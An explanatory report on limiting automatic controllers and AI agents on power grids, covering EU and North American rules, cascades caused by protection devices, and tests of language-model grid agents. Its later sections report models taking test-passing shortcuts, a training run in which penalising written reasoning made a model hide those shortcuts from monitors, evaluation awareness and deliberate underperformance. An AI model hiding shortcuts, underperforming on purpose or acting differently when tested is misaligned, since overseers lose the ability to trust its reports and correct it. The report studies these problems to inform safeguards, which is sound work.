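Logs are useful only if they record enough to reconstruct a decision. For a learned controller, they need to include the measurements it received, the version of the policy, the action it proposed, any change a shield made, the operator's decision and the resulting state of the grid. Auditors can also use these records to detect operators' over-reliance on the controller. If operators approve every recommendation within a few seconds, or approve bad ones as quickly as good ones, their approval adds little. Auditors would need approval times as well as rejection rates, since a low rejection rate could also mean that the recommendations are excellent.

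### Binding duties

As of late 2026, the rules that bind grid operators mostly concern the security of the grid, whatever software the operators use. EU law makes the transmission system operator (TSO) responsible for keeping its system within limits. In North America, NERC's mandatory reliability standards require transmission operators to act to keep their part of the grid reliable, to staff real-time positions with certified operators, and to assess the state of the system at least every 30 minutes. An operator cannot pass these duties on to a controller or its vendor.

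The EU's AI Act will add duties specific to AI. It classifies as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one of them, on quality management.

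The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A system that only optimises performance, automates work or assists users in ways unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore can't avoid the high-risk class just by describing a voltage controller as an efficiency tool.

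For high-risk systems, the Act turns several of the restrictions above into legal requirements. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign competent, trained people to oversee it and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The July amendment left both articles unchanged.

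Many existing systems may stay outside these rules for years. The duties apply to a system in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change, which matters for a controller like Jiangsu's that received a new policy twice a week but kept the same inputs, outputs and purpose.

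Swissgrid's Autopilot operates outside the EU. In April 2025, Switzerland had no law specifically on AI, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Energieversorgung* (Holles, Fulterer-Burkart and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Swiss energy office. The government planned to have a draft ready for consultation by the end of 2026. In the meantime, electricity and data protection law applied, and parts of the EU's AI Act can affect Swiss companies that do business in the EU. The need for clear rules is growing, since a quarter of the 110 Swiss utilities the study surveyed already used AI, about half of them in regular operation and half experimentally.

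As a first step, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 to submit a list of all their uses of AI, with their policies and procedures, within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission will compare these procedures with accepted frameworks for AI governance. The order requires utilities to disclose their systems but does not limit what those systems may do. It covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it includes forecasting and advisory tools as well as automatic controllers. An inventory that separated these three kinds would show how many utilities let AI act by itself.

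### Guidance and advice

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to clarify which grid systems are high-risk, but they will not be binding even once final. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the route into the high-risk class for infrastructure as narrow, because a system must meet several conditions at once.

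Examples in *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, show how hard it is to tell which systems are high-risk. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown procedures, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. Yet Cuatrecasas, another law firm, notes that under the draft guidelines classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so human involvement does not keep it out of the high-risk class. The examples presumably differ in how directly the output affects a critical function, but a vendor could describe many products either way.

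Forecasts mostly fall outside the class. The examples exclude demand forecasts and human-supervised forecasts of grid imbalances for 15-minute intervals. The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but considers the link between the forecast and any harm indirect. The imbalance example closely resembles the learned part of Swissgrid's Autopilot, except that the Autopilot uses the forecast to order energy without waiting for approval.

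None of the electricity examples describes a system that switches equipment or orders power by itself. The Commission excludes a tool that warns the control centre of outages partly because it does not act on its own, which suggests that a closed-loop controller would be harder to exclude. GridOptions is less clear, because a person makes every decision but the tool's purpose is to prevent overloads. Its lack of a learned policy would not necessarily exempt it, since the amended Act lists "search and optimisation" among the types of AI system that inspection bodies may assess. Before the amendment, Stiasny and colleagues had complained that the Act's definition of AI covers much ordinary software, and that it was unclear whether every use in critical infrastructure was high-risk.

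Other advice covers how to use AI rather than how to classify it. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treats these tools as support for human operators. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries issued joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. TenneT's first deployment follows much of this advice, but the principles would not have required its user study to include a bad recommendation.

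## When can an automatic limit itself cause a failure?

A device can make a failure worse even when it enforces its threshold exactly as set. Official investigations document this for three grid disturbances in 2003, 2016 and 2025. None of them involved a learned controller. The devices were relays and inverters with fixed settings, which act regardless of what the control room's software commands. A shield also enforces fixed thresholds, so its designers can make the same mistakes.

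Two of the three disturbances became cascades. In a cascade, one device disconnects a line or generator, which pushes a current or voltage elsewhere past another threshold and triggers the next disconnection.

### Overloaded lines in Ohio, 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where several lines failed from 15:05 onwards after touching untrimmed trees. The power they had been carrying shifted to the remaining lines. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected one of these, the 345 kV Sammis-Star line, which cut the main path for power into northern Ohio from the south-east.

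The Sammis-Star line had no short circuit. Its relay divided voltage by current, because a short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, which makes the ratio small. But the line was carrying more than its emergency rating at a low voltage, which also makes the ratio small. For example, if the current rises to 2.5 times its usual value and the voltage falls to 90%, the ratio drops to 36% of normal.

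Such a relay has three zones. The first covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips at once. The second reaches slightly past the far end and waits briefly. The third, which disconnected Sammis-Star, reaches well beyond the line and waits one to two seconds in case relays closer to the fault fail. The Task Force writes that the Sammis-Star relay "operated as it was designed to do". Over the next five minutes, another 13 important lines tripped on third-zone settings or on second-zone settings that worked like them. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had shut down.

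The relay settings did not account for how each trip would affect the other lines. Suppose four identical lines share 2,400 MW, and each relay trips above 1,100 MW. After one line fails, the other three carry 800 MW each. After a second fails, the last two carry 1,200 MW each, so their relays disconnect both. This protects each line from an overload but shuts down the whole route.

An overloaded line can often last much longer than two seconds. One Ohio line carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. The Task Force concludes that the relays did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded and accelerated it. It estimates that without the quick trips, the grid might have stayed stable for another 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for staff to disconnect some customers and keep power on for the rest. It is less certain that they would have done so, since the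 local utility, FirstEnergy, had computer failures until 15:59 that afternoon.

### A misread frequency in California, 2016

The Blue Cut Fire caused 15 short circuits on power lines in southern California on 16 August 2016. The most damaging, at 11:45, connected two of the three phases of a 500 kV line. Relays cleared it correctly in about 42 milliseconds. Solar plants across the region still reduced their output by 1,178 MW, although the fault had not cut off any of them.

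NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of the lost solar generation to inverters that measured a frequency below 57 Hz and tripped within 10 milliseconds. The western grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.

An inverter calculates frequency from how quickly the angle of the voltage wave advances, and a short circuit can shift that angle suddenly. In 10 milliseconds, a 57 Hz wave falls behind a 60 Hz wave by 3 × 360° × 0.01, or about 11 degrees. A sudden shift of 11 degrees can therefore look like a 3 Hz drop in frequency to a device that measures over so short a time. (The inverters' actual calculation is more complicated, but the error arises in the same way.)

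A 57 Hz threshold makes sense for grid frequency, but the inverters applied it to a reading from a few milliseconds of distorted local voltage, which did not reflect that frequency. A more accurate threshold would not have fixed this, because the measurement was wrong.

Unclear wording in NERC's standard also contributed. It listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz and below, and manufacturers took this to mean that their inverters had to trip. NERC recommended considering a clarification that inverters may, rather than must, trip in that range if the equipment needs protection. Another 450 MW or so was lost because inverters stopped supplying current when the voltage fell below 0.9 p.u., then took about two minutes to return to full output. Some manufacturers thought this complied with the rule against tripping because the inverters stayed electrically connected.

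The event caused no blackout, but the Californian operators found 11 such losses between August 2016 and May 2017. In NERC's simulations, a single fault could lower the voltage below 0.9 p.u. at inverters supplying about 7,200 MW. If all those inverters stopped and were slow to return, the frequency could fall far enough for relays to start disconnecting customers.

### Rising voltage in Spain, 2025

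The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with voltages that were too high. The official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, found no single cause (*Expert Panel Final Report*, March 2026). In the half hour before the blackout, power flows had oscillated. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left lines lightly loaded. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage.

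Many wind and solar plants were absorbing reactive power, which helped keep the voltage down. However, Spanish rules had them absorb it in fixed proportion to their active power, whatever the voltage. Shortly after 12:32, large plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a typical setting, this also removed about 100 MVAr of absorption just as voltages were rising.

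Plants then began to disconnect:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW starts to disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

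The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further and brought other plants closer to their own thresholds. Disconnecting lowers the risk to each plant but removes support that the whole grid needs. Suppose three plants trip at 436, 438 and 441 kV, and the loss of each raises the voltage by 3 kV. If the voltage reaches 436 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 439 kV. The second plant then disconnects, which raises the voltage to 442 kV, and the third disconnects, which raises it to 445 kV.

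The settings made this more likely. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left a margin of at most 5 kV. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable rules. Some plants disconnected without any delay, based on a voltage measured away from their grid connection point. When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400 kV grid there was at only 417.9 kV, so the excessive voltage was probably on the transformer's other side.

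Spain is therefore a less clear example than Ohio of devices working as intended. The relays enforced the thresholds people had entered, but many of those thresholds were wrong. According to pv magazine, the panel also could not establish why some plants disconnected, because some data were missing.

The emergency systems worked as designed and disconnected customers when the frequency fell. But EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a US research institute's study funded by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, notes that such schemes can make high voltages worse. Lines carry less power when demand drops, so their voltage tends to rise. Disconnecting customers was a reasonable response to low frequency, but the cascade had started with high voltage.

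The grid had also passed its N-1 security checks that morning, but, as at Odessa, such checks can miss the further losses that protection causes.

### Ride-through requirements and delays

A ride-through requirement obliges a generator to stay connected through a disturbance of a given size and duration. NERC's standard at the time of the Blue Cut Fire set these times for low frequency on the western grid:

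| Frequency | Minimum time before a generator may trip |
|---|---|
| Above 59.4 Hz | Must stay connected |
| 59.4 Hz or below | 180 seconds |
| 58.4 Hz or below | 30 seconds |
| 57.8 Hz or below | 7.5 seconds |
| 57.3 Hz or below | 0.75 seconds |
| 57.0 Hz or below | None |

At the true minimum of 59.867 Hz, every inverter should have stayed connected. The manufacturer of the inverters that misread the frequency agreed with California's grid operator to add a five-second delay before a low-frequency trip and a two-second delay before a high-frequency one. The short circuit lasted less than 0.05 seconds, so it would not have tripped the inverters under the new setting.

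A delay works well against a brief false reading, but not against a problem that persists. The Ohio relays already waited one to two seconds, and the overload outlasted that delay. A much longer delay would have kept the lines in service, but it would also have let a real short circuit continue longer whenever the nearer relays failed. Many North American regions have instead stopped using third-zone settings on lines of 230 kV and above.

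Ride-through rules also need to specify what a generator does while it stays connected. An inverter that stops supplying current for two minutes helps the grid no more during that time than one that has disconnected. NERC recommended that such inverters return to full output within five seconds, and that new ones be able to keep supplying current throughout a disturbance. Changing old equipment is harder, and one manufacturer estimated that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current when voltage falls below 0.9 p.u.

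WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, from the body that oversees reliability on the western grid, lists four more similar losses in 2024. In the largest, the grid lost 1,046 MW of solar and wind power after relays had cleared a fault normally.

### Coordinated thresholds and earlier action

Generators' disconnection thresholds must be far enough above the grid's operating limit for other equipment to correct the voltage first. On a 400 kV grid, operators might keep the voltage below 420 kV, have automatic devices absorb more reactive power as the voltage approaches that limit, and allow generators to disconnect only above 440 kV. This leaves a 20 kV margin for correcting the voltage. ENTSO-E's panel recommends that Spain adopt the 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe and that grid operators check generators' protection settings.

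How the thresholds at different plants compare matters as much as the margin at any one plant. If a hundred plants trip at 440 kV, they may disconnect together. ENTSO-E (2026) describes a related failure in North Macedonia three weeks after the Iberian blackout. The grid there was running above its 420 kV limit, and overvoltage disconnected every transformer between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks. Spreading the thresholds out could give operators some warning, but it doesn't stop a cascade if each trip raises the voltage enough to cause the next, as the example with three plants shows.

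Graded action is meant to prevent the first trip. Spain had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but staff switched them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends switching them automatically and having plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage instead of to their own output. In Ohio, the Task Force's modelling suggests that automatically disconnecting some customers at low voltage might have reduced or eliminated the later overloads. This method still cuts off customers, but operators decide in advance which ones and how much load to disconnect.

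Albustami and Taha propose checking for cascades before they begin. For each possible event, such as a plant tripping, their program predicts the voltage at every overvoltage relay and which relays would trip next. If it predicts a cascade, it searches for a fast change in reactive power that would prevent it. In simulations on five grids, including one with 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the program flagged every event that caused a second trip before slower controls could respond. A shield could use the same calculation, but it would need the real relay settings, and the Iberian investigation found that many of these differed from what the rules required.

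### The case for quick disconnection

Protection exists to keep equipment from being destroyed. A generator that disconnects undamaged can restart once the grid is stable, while one with a burnt-out transformer must wait for a repair or replacement. Keeping equipment connected regardless of the damage could therefore turn a blackout of hours into one of weeks.

Disconnection can also contain a failure. In 2003, line trips separated New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces from the unstable area, and most of both kept their power. The Task Force lists this separation among the reasons the blackout stopped where it did. Areas to the south and west, including most of PJM's grid, also stayed in service.

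This is a good argument for having protection, but a weaker one for the particular settings in these events. The 700 MW of Californian solar power disconnected in response to a frequency that never occurred, so those trips protected nothing. The overloaded Ohio lines were in real danger, though apparently over minutes rather than seconds. In Spain the danger grew as the cascade continued. The blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) quotes the panel's report as saying that the voltage exceeded 1.1 p.u. for 16 seconds. Some later trips may well have saved equipment from high voltage, but earlier trips had helped to raise it.

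### When stopping is dangerous

A shield can cause a failure if its fallback is to switch off. Suppose a learned controller runs 50 solar plants that each absorb 10 MVAr to hold the voltage down. If its data connection fails and the fallback sets every plant's reactive power to zero, the grid loses 500 MVAr of absorption at once, about three times the loss at Granada.

Holding the last command avoids that jump, but the command may soon be wrong. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, operators disconnected shunt reactors because the oscillations had lowered the voltage. Within half an hour, the voltage was too high and they needed the reactors again. A fixed fallback that suited the grid at one of these times would have been harmful at the other.

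A better fallback for these plants would be to stop following the learned controller but keep controlling the voltage. Each inverter could switch to a standard volt-VAR curve, which needs only a local measurement, and disconnect only when its own equipment is in danger. However, local curves can't always bring a whole network back into range, and a faulty voltage sensor would make an inverter adjust the voltage wrongly. Designers therefore have to test the fallback like any other action, at high and low voltage, and with all 50 plants switching to it together. They need to identify a safe action for each state of the grid, including states in which shutting off is dangerous.

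## What does grid experience teach about limiting AI agents?

An AI agent uses a language model to plan and take actions through software tools. Since 2025, several research groups have built agents that study a simulated grid, find violations of its operating limits and propose fixes. These agents are the most direct test of whether grid practice applies to AI agents, because they work with the same limits and the same kind of load flow program as the learned controllers.

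### Language-model agents for grid work

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common design as a rule. The language model interprets the request, plans the work and explains the result, while a load flow program or another trusted solver calculates every physical quantity. A separate check, called a verification gate, compares the result with the limits before it reaches the operator. If the check fails, the agent retries a limited number of times or reports that it has no valid answer.

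In one of their examples, a user asks an agent called GridDebugAgent to disconnect a line and report any problems. The agent saves a copy of the network, disconnects the line and runs a load flow, which shows voltages of 1.07 and 1.09 p.u. at two nodes, above the limit of 1.05. It lowers two generators' set points to 1.05 p.u., runs the load flow again and finds no violations.

The solver is necessary because a language model is trained to predict text, and nothing in that training ensures that its numbers satisfy the load flow equations. Its wrong numbers also come in the same confident wording as its right ones, so an operator can't spot the errors by reading. Rojas and colleagues compared language models working alone with agents that could call a solver.

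| Task | Measure | Model alone | Agent with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule car charging at one site, 20 days | Energy not delivered per day | 209–265 kWh | 28 kWh |
| Calculate the load flow of a 118-node grid | Average error in line flow | 54–99 MW | Under 0.01 MW |
| Repair 39 simulated grid failures | Cases fully repaired | 3 | 17 |

As Rojas and colleagues acknowledge, the first two results mainly show that the agents reported the solver's numbers accurately. The third is more informative, because a load flow program doesn't choose repairs. But GridDebugAgent could take up to 50 steps, while the model alone had one attempt and no simulation, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the solver rather than the extra attempts. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026.

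GridDebugAgent did worse on larger grids, repairing eight of 13 cases with 14 nodes, six with 30 and three with 57. A case counts as repaired when the load flow finds a solution with no violations. The agent may disconnect customers to achieve this, and none of the reported measures includes how much demand it disconnected, so a repair that cut off a whole district would score as well as one that adjusted a generator.

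Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025), in *GridMind*, tested an earlier prototype with six language models. All six found the cheapest generation schedule for a 118-node grid every time, though the solver does almost all of that task. The models had more to do in the next task, which was to name the five lines whose failure would be most serious. Five models gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, listed one different line and reported a worst overload of 165%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to differences between the models, but the worst overload after a single failure has one correct value for a given grid. Unless the runs used different settings, either GPT-5 Mini was wrong or the other five missed the worst case.

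A sample log from the same system shows another weakness. The agent reported that the calculation had converged with no violations, yet total generation was 3,868 MW and demand was 4,242 MW. Generation has to cover demand plus losses, so at least 374 MW was unaccounted for. The language model flagged the gap as probably a reporting mismatch and advised the user to check. The software that assessed the solution still gave it 7.2 out of 10 and accepted it. According to Jin and colleagues, the system checks that the power imbalance is below 0.0001 p.u. (0.01 MW on the usual scale), so that check presumably used different numbers from those in the answer.

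*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on harder cases, with up to 29 violations at once, on simulated grids of up to 69 nodes. The agent cleared every case with four of six language models, but only 63% and 44% with the two smallest. All six worked behind the same safety checks, which, like the shield that filtered random actions, could reject bad plans but not produce good ones.

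A control room would also need records of what such an agent did. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement rather than a survey, but *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports a related worry among regulators. The New York officials who ordered an inventory of utilities' AI said that its growing use creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

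Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains that an AI system's behaviour is difficult to reconstruct because it depends on data, configuration and policies as well as on a model that can answer the same question differently each time. GridDebugAgent, for example, runs its model at a setting that makes its word choice partly random, so an investigator who repeats a request later may get a different plan. The utility therefore has to store each plan, tool call and result as it is produced. GridMind already links every number in its answers to a stored solver result. That would let an auditor trace the 165%, but it wouldn't explain why the model chose those five lines.

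### Limits kept apart from the goal

On a grid, limits determine which actions are permitted, and cost only ranks those actions. The closest counterpart for an AI agent is a runtime rule, a condition that ordinary software checks every time the agent calls a tool. An instruction in the prompt, the text that gives the model its task, is weaker because the model may not follow it. GridMind's prompt tells the model never to invent solver results, and separate software rejects results that are incomplete or in the wrong format.

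In the car-charging test, no rule enforced the site's 50 kW limit, and GPT-4o's schedules peaked at 77 kW on average. They also looked cheaper than the solver's, at $95 a day compared with $101. Claude Sonnet 4.6's schedules looked cheaper still, at $63, because they left even more cars uncharged, so ranking by cost alone would have favored the schedules that delivered the least energy.

Developers also need to keep some of their monitoring out of the training goal. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find shortcuts, such as code written to pass a test without doing the task. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that a weaker model could catch a stronger model's shortcuts by reading the stronger model's reasoning, and that this can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. Adding the monitor's verdict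 to the reward also produced more capable and better-aligned agents, as long as the training pressure stayed low.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

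Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives a fuller account. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If those signs track the true number, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who only counted mentions in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Both figures come from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

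This problem is much less likely with a voltage controller, which can change a voltmeter's reading only by changing the voltage. A language model writes the text that the monitor reads, so training can change the text without changing the behaviour. Developers who want the model's written reasoning to remain useful as evidence have to leave it out of the reward, and they also need to measure the effects of the agent's actions.

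### A small set of permitted actions

Grid-Agent can only open or close certain switches, add a battery at a node and reduce demand. Zhang and colleagues cap the number of batteries and the share of each customer's demand that the agent may cut. The model must answer with a list of tool calls in a fixed format, and is prompted to try switching first and cutting demand last. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate system, doesn't let the language model choose the solver, so the agent can't pick a cruder calculation that happens to favour its plan.

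Tool permissions do the same job for agents in general. A company might let an agent read its code and propose changes but not publish them. How much each tool can do matters more than how many tools the agent has. A tool that runs any command on a computer gives an agent far more abilities than one that only looks up a customer's order.

An AI agent's actions, like a voltage controller's set points, can each be harmless but do damage together. An agent that may place orders of up to £100 can spend £5,000 in 50 orders, so it also needs a limit on the total. An agent that may read confidential files and send email could send the wrong file to a customer, even though each permission is reasonable alone.

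A list of permitted actions can also be too short. GPT-4.1 Nano, the weakest model in the Grid-Agent test, used demand reduction for only 3% of its actions. Zhang and colleagues think this may explain some of its failures in cases that needed it. The model was allowed to use demand reduction, but a designer who took it off the list would have caused the same failures. The list would also need changes for live operation, since a control room can't normally install a battery within minutes. Zhang and colleagues did not compare longer and shorter lists, so their results don't show how much safety the restriction adds.

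TenneT's fixed shortlist of switching plans is much more restrictive than any of these. An office could copy it by letting an agent choose only among procedures that staff have already studied. This would suit routine work such as resetting accounts, but it would give up most of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive.

### Checks and simulation before an action takes effect

Grid-Agent tests each plan on a copy of the network. A load flow shows whether the plan clears the violations, and a validator accepts the plan only if no new violations have appeared. If the plan brings no improvement, the system restores the copy and the model plans again.

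Software developers call such an isolated copy a sandbox. The agent can change files and run programs there without reaching the real system. One test in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a study of Google's Gemini models, places the model in an isolated container, asks it to make an algorithm faster, and checks whether it cheats.

A check covers only what its designers put into it. Grid-Agent's validator checks for voltages out of range, overloaded lines and disconnected nodes. It doesn't appear to test N-1 security, so it could accept a plan that leaves the grid one failure away from an overload. The evaluation also used a simulator both to check the plans and to score them, so the perfect scores don't show how the system would handle wrong impedances, ignored commands or other differences between a model and a live grid. Every test was a simulation on a small benchmark network,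 which isn't enough to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the safety mechanisms make the system suitable for critical infrastructure. They also describe the system as an exploration rather than a finished product.

The comparison works best for programming. A sandbox can run the actual program, so the test differs less from real use. But a program that passes every test can still fail in an untested case. In the worst case, the agent writes code that only satisfies the tests, the kind of shortcut Google was trying to penalise.

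Restoring an earlier state also has limits outside the sandbox. A version control system, which stores every past state of a set of files, can undo a bad edit in seconds, but nobody can take back an email that a customer has read, and closing a switch again doesn't undo a blackout. Actions like these need a check beforehand that can stop them. GridMind showed the user a score of 7.2 out of 10, but the score didn't block any action.

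### Authority widened in stages

One commercial product is introduced in the grid industry's usual stages. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), a short case description from the association of European electricity companies, covers an agent that works with a control room's existing software. It monitors incoming measurements, uses a language model to choose which analyses to run, and gives a recommendation to the operator, who keeps the final authority. The introduction takes about 12 months, starting with silent running (termed "shadow operation" in the description), followed by an assisted pilot and then full use.

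The reported results are impressive, with operators accepting 70–85% of the recommendations, deciding 40–65% faster and seeing up to 60% fewer voltage violations. However, the figures presumably come from the vendor, and the description omits the utility, the number of sites and the comparison period. The acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. It is reassuring that operators reject some advice, but we can't tell whether they reject the right advice. They may decide faster because the agent presents the evidence well or because they check less.

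For AI agents in general, the simplest restriction of this kind is an approval step, where the software pauses until a person agrees. Requiring approval for every action soon becomes impractical. GridDebugAgent made about 42 tool calls per case on its largest grid, so a person who took 20 seconds to approve each call would spend 14 minutes on one repair. Most of those calls only read data or run a simulation. It makes more sense to let them through and require approval before the agent changes something real, especially something hard to reverse. People would then have fewer requests to review and more time for each, though the research on automation bias suggests they could still approve a bad one out of habit.

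Frequent model updates make it harder to build a track record. Rojas and colleagues note that the available language models change within months. If a utility takes a year to move from shadow operation to full use, a newer model may come out before it finishes. The utility can then keep the old model and forgo the improvements, or switch and repeat part of the trial.

### A tested fallback

Under Rojas and colleagues' design rule, an agent that can't produce a valid result returns a failure message instead of a number. This is a good fallback for an agent that only answers questions, since the operator can run the study by hand. Their charging test never triggered this fallback, because no tool call failed in the 20 days. To test it, a utility would have to cause a failure on purpose, for example by making the solver return an error or an incomplete file.

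Fallbacks are harder to design for agents that act, because stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause harm, as it can on a grid. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and a safety rule halts it after 6,000. The company has two incomplete databases, and a billing program that reads only one of them will miss thousands of customers. A better fallback keeps the old database in use until the agent has copied and checked all the records, so stopping at any point leaves a working system.

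Many agents also stop when they reach a cap on the number of steps. GridDebugAgent reached its cap more often on larger grids, and 22 of its 39 cases ended without a full repair. Stopping before a repair is complete does no damage in a simulation, but it would leave a live grid in whatever state the last action had produced, which might be worse than the starting point. GridDebugAgent can save copies of the network, but Rojas and colleagues don't report what happens when it has to restore one after a failed repair. They list better ways of recovering from failed checks as future work.

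### Where the comparison fails

Grid operators can limit a controller because they agree on what to measure. A voltage limit of 1.05 p.u. has a clear meaning, and a voltmeter costs little. Many harms an AI agent could do have no such measure. An agent might give a customer misleading advice, treat job applicants unfairly or leave the main risk out of a report summary. People can judge single cases, but they often disagree, and software can't test a rule such as "don't mislead anyone" the way it tests a voltage. A language model can judge instead, but it is also a learned system and makes errors of its own.

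Even within grid work, checks get much weaker when there is no solver. In Rojas and colleagues' wind forecasting study, the language model made the forecast itself. The only checks were that the answer had the right format and lay between zero and 1,500 kW, the physical range of the wind power, so a forecast of 1,400 kW for a calm day would pass.

Open-ended work also has no accurate simulator. A load flow program can predict, at least roughly, what a switching action will do to every line, but no program can predict as well how a supplier will respond to an offer or what a reader will do after an agent's message. Swissgrid had a mild form of this problem when traders' behaviour changed and its forecasts became harder to make. An agent that negotiates or gives advice constantly faces such reactions. A sandbox can contain its mistakes during a test, but it doesn't show what the same actions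 would lead to outside.

An AI agent that writes text also has too many possible actions to list, far more than even a grid's topology actions. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible strings of ten words. Most are nonsense, but a designer still can't sort the rest into permitted and forbidden in advance. Restricting whom the agent may write to and how often helps, but most of the possible harm comes from what it writes. Text is also a problem as an input, because an agent may follow instructions in a document it reads, whereas a faulty sensor can mislead a voltage controller only through wrong readings.

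Another difference is that a language model may recognise that it is being tested, while a voltage policy, which receives only a few hundred numbers, cannot. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* measures this by having another model judge how often Gemini seems aware of an evaluation, and Google covers both evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its report on Gemini 4 Argon. Such awareness weakens the evidence on which staged authority depends, because good results count only if the agent would behave the same way afterwards, though awareness alone doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in a test. Shadow operation on real tasks probably helps because the inputs are genuine, but it can't show how the agent behaves once its actions have consequences.

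Spending caps, narrow permissions and reversible steps transfer fairly well from grids to AI agents because they need no simulator and no measure of good judgement. Shields transfer only to tasks where someone can predict the effect of an action, such as programming and engineering calculations.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Some researchers want to go further and prove that an AI system will stay within its limits. The best-known attempt is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would analyse and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The aim was to give numerical safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

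In this approach, experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, with AI's help, and a specification of exactly what must not happen. An AI system then has to supply a proof that its proposed actions meet the specification in that model, and a separate program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the action doesn't go ahead. The robust invariant set for the nine-node grid is a small example of such a guarantee.

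The main argument for this approach is that a proof covers every case in the model, while a test covers only the cases somebody ran. The approach also doesn't require trusting the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A short, well-understood program can therefore check a proof produced by a system that nobody understands. An agent also wouldn't gain anything by recognising that it was being tested, since the proof has to hold for every case in the model.

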